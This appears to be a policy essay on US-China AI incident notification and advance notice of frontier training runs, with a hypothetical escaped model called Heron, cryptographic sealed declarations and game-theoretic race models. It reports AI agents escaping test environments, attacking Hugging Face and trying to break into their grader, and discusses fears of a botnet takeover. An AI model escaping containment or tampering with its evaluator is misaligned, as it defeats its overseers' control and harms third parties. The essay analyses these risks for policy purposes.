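Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent singled out an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Bloomberg's report, which Mint published as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, still described the AI dialogue as a place where the countries "can notify each other on threats". But Bessent and He, who had negotiated the channel, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting about it in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South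 China Morning Post.

udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the dialogue as due that month. There seems to be no public account of the meeting, and neither government appears to have announced it or a result. It may have been held quietly or postponed. In December the Free Press Journal called the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism unclear.

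By early October, Rudd had told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running. Bessent's wording five weeks later and the December report both count against this. All three accounts could be right if officials were already passing messages informally but had yet to set up a proper line. Without a published start date, outsiders can't tell whether that was the case.

The two militaries had more contact that autumn. American and Chinese defence officials spent two days in Washington in early November discussing crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These groups already have members, a subject and regular meetings, although progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents was slow. At the start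 of December, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again within days, and the G20 summit in Miami was the next chance to set up the AI channel in the same way.

### One alert, from detection to reply

The unpublished details would matter most when someone tried to use the channel. This could happen if the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model whose incident notice appeared earlier, were in California and the hospital were in Chengdu.

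A copy of Heron leaves its test environment at 04:10 UTC on 2 August, when it is lunchtime in Chengdu and 21:10 the previous evening in California. At 05:30 the hospital's computers fail. Staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere, and nobody dies. By 10:00 Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to an American data centre. At 13:00, six in the morning in California, an engineer reads the overnight logs, realises what has happened and shuts the copy down.

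The company now has to tell its government, but it may not know which office to call. Neither government has said who will staff the channel, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. The company might call CAISI, which tests its models, or the FBI, or the Treasury, because Bessent negotiated the agreement. If it calls the wrong office, the alert could sit in someone's inbox. Suppose the alert reaches the right person at 18:00, when it is 2 p.m. in Washington and 2 a.m. in Beijing.

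That official must decide whether the event is an incident. Under Bessent's September wording, it would have to be a national security event, and a hospital losing its computers for a day without any deaths might not qualify. Under his November wording, it would only have to be serious, and the hospital outage probably would qualify. The governments have published no threshold in deaths, money or machines, so a cautious official could spend hours getting a legal opinion, and a reluctant one could decide that the event didn't qualify. Either might stop the alert without breaking any rule.

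If the official decides to send the alert, the developer wants it to omit how Heron got in, to protect its trade secrets. An intelligence officer wants the same omission, because Heron used an unknown flaw in hospital software that his agency might like to exploit. The hospital needs that detail most, to fix the flaw. Neither state has published the minimum content for an alert, so this one could go out without it.

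The warning goes out at 20:00 UTC, which is four in the morning in Beijing. A duty officer may or may not be there to receive it, and nobody has said how that officer would know it was genuine. If the receiving office opens at nine, someone reads the message at 01:00 UTC on 3 August, almost 21 hours after the copy escaped and 15 hours after Chinese investigators traced it. The warning would have been worth much more before they traced the copy, because now it looks like an explanation from a sender who has been caught.

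The procedure for what follows an alert is also unpublished. Beijing would want to know whether other copies were loose, and might ask for the logs, while Washington would want assurance that nobody was preparing to retaliate. But no known rule requires the recipient to acknowledge the message, gives the sender a deadline for answering questions or keeps the exchange confidential. Chinese officials could read the notice out at a press conference the next day as an American confession. That might bring them good publicity, but it would make American officials warier of reporting the next accident.

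The two governments could fill most of these gaps without revealing anything about a future model. They could name two offices that are open all night, agree on a form with five or six compulsory lines, require an acknowledgement within an hour, and promise not to publish a notice without the sender's consent. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two sides should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to the Free Press Journal.

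Heron is one of the easier cases, because one company ran the model and one country suffered. It would be harder if a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank. Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Washington might call this a Chinese incident, and Beijing would presumably reply that the developer had published the weights months before and didn't know who was using them. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send warnings about serious incidents involving "its models", but that phrase leaves unclear who owns a model that anyone can copy.

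A channel for incidents that have already done serious harm would also miss the danger Bessent described in May, criminals stealing the weights of an unreleased model. When the weights are stolen, the theft has not yet caused harm outside the developer.

Near misses raise a similar problem. CCTV, citing CNN, reported that an American naval patrol began preparing to board a merchant ship after an AI chatbot helped an intelligence analyst conclude, wrongly, that the ship was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report just before the operation. If the ship had been Chinese, the navy would have had very little reason to tell Beijing about the mistake, even though Beijing would have had good reason to want to know.

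### Would the warning work?

A fair objection is that even an incident notice reveals that a model exists and something of what it can do. One notice reveals little, but an analyst with ten could work out how quickly such models were improving and which companies had trouble controlling them. The recipient's reply also reveals information. If Beijing says it had noticed nothing, Washington learns that an important network is badly guarded.

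Some supporters of talks want them partly for this reason. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument to make in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read it, and it will confirm what the more suspicious of them already think.

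The governments could reduce the problem by limiting the duty to incidents that reach the other country. The recipient would then usually have its own evidence, so the notice would add less to what it knows. But the governments would lose reports of near misses that stay within one country, which could help them learn how to prevent accidents that cross a border. I think the narrower duty is the better place to start, since a government is more likely to keep it.

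A warning may also fail because the recipient doesn't believe it, and an attacker could send a false one as cover. How much a notice should reassure the recipient depends on how often the sender sends false ones. For example, a rival might make 100 intrusions, of which 80 are accidents and 20 are attacks. If it reported 72 of the accidents and sent false notices for six of the attacks, the recipient would receive 78 notices, 72 of them true, and could be about 92% sure that a reported intrusion was an accident. Only eight of the 22 unreported intrusions, or 36%, would be accidents.

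If the rival sent a false notice with every attack, the recipient would get 92 notices, but still only 72 would be true. That is 78%, slightly worse than the 80% it would have assumed with no channel. A channel is therefore useful only as long as attackers mostly avoid using it.

Governments have some reason to trust a warning. If it were cover for a deliberate operation, accurate addresses and instructions for stopping the intrusion would end that operation, and false ones would soon expose the sender. But an attacker who had already finished could send accurate details without losing anything, so an early warning deserves more trust than a late one. The same figures also show that once a channel exists, a silent government looks guilty, even when its own company hasn't told it about the accident.

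The recipient may also fail to answer. China has left American officers' calls on military hotlines unanswered, and there is no obvious reason why it would answer a line more reliably just because the line is for AI. An unanswered alert can still be useful, because a technician can block the addresses in it without a minister's permission. But the alert has to reach the technician, and an office that ignores calls for political reasons may not pass messages on either.

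One weakness of the present channel is its link to trade talks. Trade negotiators set it up, and udn reports that preparations for the dialogue were being made through the trade-talks mechanism. The tariff truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it by only two months, according to Mint. If the trade talks collapse in January, either government might be tempted to stop answering the AI line in protest, which would leave its own hospitals without a warning. A separate office with a routine weekly test message would be harder to suspend, and its staff would know whether the other end was working.

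## The case for advance notice of frontier work

Incident notices go out only after something has gone wrong. Supporters of advance notice think this may be too late, because the danger could begin when a company trains a model or first uses it internally, well before outsiders hear of it.

### Danger before release

Several of the AI accidents of summer 2026 involved powerful models that companies had not released. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes such models breaking out of closed test environments, reaching the open internet and attempting cyberattacks. In the best-known case, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in six to 12 months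 a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Heron's alert went out almost 16 hours after the copy escaped, and such a swarm might have taken over the internet by then.

Amodei also worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces the next, better models. This work happens inside a company and at first harms nobody, so there is no incident to report. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. Still, the promise shows that a leading developer considers the first internal use of a model risky. A capability notice would also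 be convenient at that point, since a government could test the model and warn its rival before the model began helping to build its successor.

In an op-ed for Caixin, Gilad Abiri called the incident channel a good first step and suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Even those requirements could come too late if a developer had already used its model privately for six months.

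The other argument for advance notice is that without it, governments have to guess what their rivals are doing. In September, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He may be right, but he ruled out a pause based on a prediction of what a rival would do. A government that suspected a secret breakthrough might go further and sabotage a data centre, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Advance notices would replace some of this guesswork if the recipient believed them.

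### What the existing proposals ask for

Many people want the two countries to coordinate on frontier AI, but few have asked either government to tell the other what it is about to train. One can compare the proposals more easily by looking for the words "notify", "register" and "declare", and then checking who would receive the information.

Registering AI work usually means telling one's own government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists. At the first, in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged developers to demonstrate safety "before training and deploying" their systems, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for "domestic registration"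 of AI models and training runs above a threshold. Under such a rule, an American company would register its run in Washington and a Chinese company in Beijing, and neither government would have to tell the other.

The Venice meeting in September 2024 came closer to notification between states. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the plan, in which national safety authorities would meet and commit to model registration, disclosures and incident reporting. But under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would still prove to their own authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help. An international body could later set standards for checking that each state enforces this requirement.

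A workshop in Singapore divided the work similarly. According to a summary by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that co-hosted the workshop, national governments can require risk assessments and reports, while international cooperation concentrates on red lines and safeguards against catastrophe.

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the size of training runs in FLOP and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how developers use them. These limits depend on declarations of each run's size, but a government that wanted the declarations only for earlier warnings would have to accept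 a ban as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that the agreement would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request does not mention advance notice, but Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out that collective pacing requires a way for companies and countries to verify that the others are keeping to the agreement. It is hard to verify a rival's work without first being told something about it.

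Amodei's September essay proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the part on China describes four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, but includes only one sentence on sharing information with Beijing, and that sentence is about incidents. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers a global agreement on pace unlikely and wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

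The state-backed Global Times called the Anthropic CEO's essay on slowing AI a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese foreign ministry asked for an "open, inclusive" approach, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. An American request for advance notices would probably get a similar reception if it too were paired with tighter chip controls.

The clearest model for notification is a scheme for companies that *Coordinated Pausing* set out in 2023. A developer that finds dangerous capabilities in a model pauses its work, and the other developers learn of the discovery so that they can pause too. A similar message between governments would be a capability notice. Washington or Beijing would find a duty to pause much harder to accept than the notice.

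The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes perhaps the most direct way to build on the present talks. The two governments would add loss of control and recursive self-improvement to an agenda previously focused on financial stability and misuse, and would build mechanisms for detecting covert development. Voluntary pledges between laboratories would come first and binding rules later.

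### Making a notice reveal less

Both governments would be more willing to notify if a notice revealed less. The sender can give ranges, delay the notice or combine several developers' figures, though each method makes the warning less useful.

Heron's advance notice gave a total of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a start date of 1 March, from which a rival that knew the data centre could work out the finish date. Suppose it had said only "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP". Heron's chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run would take between

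10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days,

and

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

The training run could end at any time from 30 March to the middle of December. A competitor can't plan much around such a wide range, but its government still learns that a stronger model may exist by the spring. The two sides would have to agree on the ranges beforehand, because a sender that chose its own could hide an enormous run in a range from 10^25 to 10^29 operations.

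Governments could avoid revealing a run's start date in advance by reporting the run after it begins. If they reported runs 30 days after the start, Heron's notice would go out on 31 March, two months before the run ended. That would be too late for advance notice of the training, but not of the deployment. With a six-month delay, the notice would go out on 1 September, a month after Heron had broken into the hospital.

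A government can also add up its developers' figures, a method called aggregation:

> Companies in our territory will begin five large training runs in the next six months, using about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

An aggregate notice hides which company is doing what, but it can also hide the run that matters most. A total of 2 × 10^27 FLOP across five runs could mean five runs of 4 × 10^26 each, or four of 10^26 and one of 1.6 × 10^27, which is four times as large as any run in the first case. Adding a range for the largest run would solve this. Aggregation also works badly where few developers are large enough to be included. If there are only two and one publishes its figures, the rival state can subtract them from the total to find the other's.

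### Sealed declarations

A government might put every detail on record if its rival couldn't read the record yet. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two files with the same string.

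A sealed declaration would work as follows:

1. The sender writes a detailed record of a training run, with the developer, site, chips, compute, dates and purpose.
2. It adds a long random number to the record.
3. It calculates the hash of the two together and sends only the hash, which the recipient stores with the date.
4. Later, perhaps after two years or during a dispute, the sender "opens" the declaration by handing over the record and the random number.
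5. The recipient calculates the hash again. If the result matches the stored one, the sender has not changed the record since the day it sent the hash.

The sender transmits h = H(m, r), where m is the record, r is the random number and H is the hash function. The sender reveals m and r later.

The random number prevents a rival from guessing the record. If a rival can narrow a record down to ten developers, 50 sites, 365 start dates and 100 compute figures, there are 10 × 50 × 365 × 100 = 18.25 million possible records. Without the random number, an ordinary computer could hash them all in under a minute and find the match. A 256-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by about 10^77, which makes the search infeasible.

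If an American official in 2028 accused Beijing of having hidden a large run the year before, Beijing could open its declaration and prove that it had recorded the run before it started. If it had hashed each line of the declaration separately, each with its own random number, it could reveal the compute and the start date without revealing the site.

A sealed declaration doesn't warn the recipient when it arrives, because the hash of a harmless run looks like the hash of a dangerous one. Opening it later doesn't prove that the record was true or complete. A state could seal false figures, or declare nine runs and leave out the tenth. It could also seal two contradictory records and later open whichever suited it. To prevent this, the rules could allow only one declaration per quarter and require the sender to open all of them eventually. A fixed timetable would also stop the arrival of a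 hash from revealing that a run was about to begin.

Even with these weaknesses, sealing makes lying riskier, because the sender has to commit to a story before it knows what the rival will find out. The recipient can later compare the opened record with other evidence, such as what it knows about the sender's chips. Sealing would work best alongside an open notice. The notice could state that a run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP will begin this quarter, and the sealed record would let the sender prove later which exact figures it had recorded at the time.

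### Starting with small notices

Under staged reciprocity, the two governments would start with small notices that reveal little, move on to fuller ones if both kept up, and stop if either stopped. Washington and Beijing might exchange sealed declarations for six months, then add the number of large runs, then their size ranges, and finally notices about hacking capabilities. If the exchange collapsed at the second stage, neither side would have lost much.

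A simple calculation shows when a government would keep its side of the exchange. Let an honest notice cost its sender *c* and be worth *b* to its recipient, and let *d* be the chance that there will be another round if both sides keep notifying. A government that always notifies gains *b* − *c* in each round, for an expected total of (*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*). A government that stays silent gains *b* once and then nothing, because its rival stops too. Notifying is the better choice if

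(*b* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*) > *b*, which simplifies to *d* > *c* ÷ *b*.

If a state loses 2 units by sending a notice and gains 5 by receiving one, the exchange lasts as long as each side sees more than a 40% chance of another round. If a more revealing notice raises the loss to 4 while the gain stays at 5, that chance must be above 80%.

This assumes that the rival notices the silence at once. If it takes four rounds to notice, the condition becomes *d*^4 > *c* ÷ *b*, and even the notice with the lower *c* needs a *d* of about 80%. The exchange is also fragile when one side expects to win the race soon. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", and a minister who believes this will not give up an advantage now for next year's notices.

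AI companies offer a small example of reciprocity. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI promised to match it. But the two companies face the same courts and press, which makes a broken promise easier to expose than it would be between the United States and China.

An appendix to the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues also builds up in stages. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead wants the United States to start by pausing its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China didn't respond, the United States would have given up part of its lead by pausing, but very little by giving a small notice.

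Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, doubt that a formal agreement is possible. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI accident has killed people, and says the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown does not yet exist. The two governments could agree to exchange notices without Senate ratification, since they agreed on the incident channel without a treaty. Exchanging notices would also give officials practice in telling each other what their companies are training, which would help if Harris is right that a disaster will come first.

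### Whether the exchange would be worth it

Even a notice vague enough for a state to send can be useful. A hospital could not learn from "one large run this quarter" which flaw to repair, but a government would know when to have its defenders ready and when to start asking for test results. Notice could also correct an exaggerated fear. If American analysts expected ten large Chinese runs and received a believable notice of three, they would have less reason to assume the worst.

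Coarse notices are least useful against recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an existing model to do AI research without starting a training run large enough to report. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Notices would therefore have to cover using a model for AI research as well as training it. Anthropic's 14-day wait suggests that a company can at least identify the day such use begins.

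The leading state's objection, that it would give away more than it received, is harder to answer. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times, so if both used the same threshold, American companies would probably have many more runs to report.

Whether that is a bad bargain depends on how much time the United States needs to make its models safe. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The American lead is only about seven months, so the United States couldn't take that long without letting China catch up. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and concludes that international coordination is probably required. If either is right, the United States has good reason to want an agreement with China, and notices would help it judge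 whether the agreement was working. But if a few more weeks of testing would be enough, the United States could do that testing without an agreement and keep its secrets.

Some Americans want both to lengthen the US lead over China and to prepare for cooperation. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend both in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, along with technology that would let countries verify an agreement without trusting each other. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. An exchange of notices would not lock either country into its current position, so Beijing might accept it more readily. But a threat seems a poor way to start an exchange, because a government forced into one can comply by sending notices that contain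 almost no information.

### Signs of a move beyond incident notices

The clearest sign of change would be an official message about a model that had not yet harmed anyone. Either government could send one without a new agreement, for example by telling the other a week before one of its companies released a model with unusual hacking skills. A similar notice from the recipient before its own companies' next release would be better evidence than another promise of transparency.

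In the next joint statement, the words "planned" or "before release", or a threshold in FLOP, would also point to advance notice, while "incidents" and "best practices" would indicate no change. Notices based on a model's capabilities would need an agreed test score or level of ability. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set levels at which a model needs extra caution, but that they share no benchmark. If Washington and Beijing agreed on even one benchmark, probably for cyberattacks, Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could become an exchange of results.

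A new domestic rule might appear earlier. If either government required its developers to report large training runs before starting them, it would have information to share with the other. It might want that information only for itself, so the clause to look for is one that lets officials share it with a foreign government.

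## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous

Opponents of notices expect a government that learns of its rival's progress to speed up, while supporters expect it to stop assuming the worst. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models in which the racers choose how careful to be. The models' results differ, mainly because of their assumptions about luck, how much each side hates to lose, and whether the racers can respond to each other.

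### A race without luck

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that several later ones extend. Teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. It can lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- The safety level (*s*) runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions, and each team chooses its own.
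- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others will do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With two teams, the formulas come down to these, with a ceiling of 1:

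| What the teams know | The winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ 2*e* |
| Their own capability only (private information) | its capability ÷ (1 + *e*) |
| Both capabilities (public information) | its lead ÷ *e* |

Suppose that µ is 2, enmity is 1, and both teams know that the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the follower 1.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, equal to its lead, and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2. The follower's AI would then have only about a 20% chance of working, but at this level of enmity the follower gets nothing from losing, so it would try. The leader therefore cuts its precautions until the follower could not win even by taking none.

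For other levels of enmity, the follower compares its payoff from letting the leader win, (1 − *e*) × *s*, with its payoff from overtaking, *s* minus the lead. The two are equal when *s* is the lead divided by *e*, so that is the most careful the leader can be.

If the same two teams had kept their capabilities secret, the leader would have chosen 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the risk would have been only 25%. It would have known that it was strong, but not that anyone was close behind. Other pairs of teams give different results:

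| Leader and follower | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 80% | 70% |

With these settings, public information raises the risk whenever the follower has more than half the leader's capability. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 33% when information is private and 42% when it is public. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when information is private, only a weak team takes big risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. When information is public, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close. Both situations become rarer as capabilities vary more widely, but a close runner-up remains more likely than a field of weak teams.

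According to the paper's abstract, information increases the danger, but the paper's formulas sometimes give the opposite result. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. The paper later notes that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are both low.

In both examples, the risk is zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This supports silence between rivals only if each is also ignorant of its own capability, and a government that tells its rival nothing still knows something about its own companies. The fair comparison is therefore between private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and public information, where all capabilities are known.

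Applying the model to the United States and China requires comparing the American lead, about seven months, with the time that complete precautions would take. If they would delay a developer by a year, the lead is worth roughly 0.6 on the model's scale; if they would take two years, it is worth 0.3. At maximum enmity, those figures are also the leader's safety levels. Both governments already know the approximate lead from released AI systems, so much of the effect of publicity, good or bad, has already happened. A capability notice would matter if it changed their estimate of the lead. For example, if Beijing learned that an unreleased American system was further ahead than it had thought, the Americans could be more careful under this model.

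### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of these rules but allow the weaker side to win by luck. The chance that a state wins is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *d* is its advantage in capability minus safety, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With an advantage of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 82% if *m* is 5 and 95% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, as it does in the 2013 model.

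States have less reason to lower their safety levels when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Suppose two equal states have complete precautions and an enmity of 0.9. If one lowers its safety level by 0.1 when *m* is 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, which isn't worth the added risk of disaster. When *m* is 10, and luck matters less, the same change raises its chance to 73%, which is worth the risk.

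As luck plays a larger part in the race, close rivals who know they are close become much more careful. When states keep their progress secret, their risk-taking falls more slowly, because a state that knows it is weak still fears a stronger rival and keeps taking risks. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

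Some researchers expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the project. If AI develops in the same way, capability notices would be safest now and most dangerous near the finish, when a government would most want them. Two governments could agree to exchange notices early and stop later, but each would infer from the other's decision to stop that the finish was near.

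It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. More compute reliably improves models, which suggests that the side with more chips should nearly always win. But Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at one kind of coding despite China's shortage of chips, so the order isn't fixed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find their pattern in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But after learning the truth, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't have been the only cause.

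The space race is a better fit. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, when the Soviet and American space programs were close. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority before the launch, but he did afterward, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

In both models, what states know about capability is set by assumption. No state decides whether to disclose its own capability, and none can spy or lie. The models cover only information about capability, so we can learn little from them about a notice that describes only a developer's precautions.

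### When both sides can slow down

Each team in these two models chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down in return for its rival doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

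If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can settle at the pace of safety research, and it is no longer stable for both to always race at full speed. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead.

Secrecy matters most at intermediate risk. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees the other's new AI models only when they go on sale, after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds. The following values come from putting the figures from one of their examples into their formula, with a constant risk once AI gets ahead of safety. Keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.400 times a firm's starting profit rate. Breaking away is worth 0.345 times that rate if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if it takes 0.3 units of time to notice, and 0.410 if it takes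 one unit. A firm therefore does better by breaking away once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units. These units don't correspond to any particular number of months.

A capability notice sent when a developer starts using a model internally would shorten this delay. This is probably the best theoretical argument for such notices, and it applies to the models a rival knows least about. But notices would only make restraint possible, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay. They would also make no difference if both sides thought the risk was very low. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-seeking firms and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

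In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if the danger is high enough, each firm in a race wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. When the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in. A believable notice that one side had stopped would end the wait. In an older model, *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard giving up one kind of technology. When the rewards of leading are high, this bargain prevents a race only for certain gaps between the two sides, so they would need to know roughly how far apart they were.

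The 2013 model can also represent a shared fear of losing control of AI. Suppose a government values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the model's scale, where a disaster counts as 0 and a government's own success as 1, the rival's success is then worth 0.9, so enmity, the gap between the two successes, is only 0.1. A government that leads by 0.3 could take complete precautions, because the follower would rather lose than risk a disaster.

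The model leaves out the possibility that a notice could change this fear. A report that an AI system had repeatedly escaped from its test environment might convince the rival that a disaster was more likely, or worse, than it had thought. It would also show that the system was very capable, so it could make the rival both more frightened and more eager to catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as a separate quantity and works out how great it must be before pausing is in a state's own interest.

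Governments may also race because they distrust each other's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a state that doesn't know whether its rival would use a decisive advantage in AI to violate the state's sovereignty. Washington and Beijing could exchange accurate test scores and still not know each other's intentions.

### Open enough to check, closed enough to be safe

The discussion so far has assumed that public information is true. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study what a state loses by proving that it is telling the truth. They ask why rivals so seldom limit their weapons when doing so would save both of them money. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything. They therefore look for a reason why states refuse such inspections.

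One explanation for why rivals fail to reach arms control deals is that inspectors see more than they came to check. An inspector looking for banned weapons at a base also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to reveal enough for the rival to detect cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has seen than keep to the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, there is no deal. On this account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

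Suppose the United States and China promise to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP. China would gain 10 points from a hidden run that went undetected and lose 20 if it were caught, so it has no reason to cheat if the chance of discovery is at least one in three. Power records would give the United States a 20% chance of discovering a hidden run, chip counts by inspectors 50%, and full access to the computers' logs 90%. China will tolerate chip counts but not access to the logs, which would expose its developers' methods and the weak points of their networks. Chip counts are therefore enough to deter cheating, and both sides can accept them. If an undetected run gained China 40 points, however, the chance of discovery would have to be at least two in three. Only access to the logs would provide that, and the deal would fail because China would refuse it.

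Coe and Vaynman show that without such a conflict, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This suggests another reading of David Sacks's complaint that the United States can't verify what China does. Perhaps verification is possible but neither government would accept the openness it requires.

Their argument assumes that full access would reveal any cheating, which is more plausible for warships than for AI. An inspector could visit every data centre in China and still miss a new training method known only to an engineer. Ordinary civilian work also looks much like the work that worries the rival. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this general problem in arms control.

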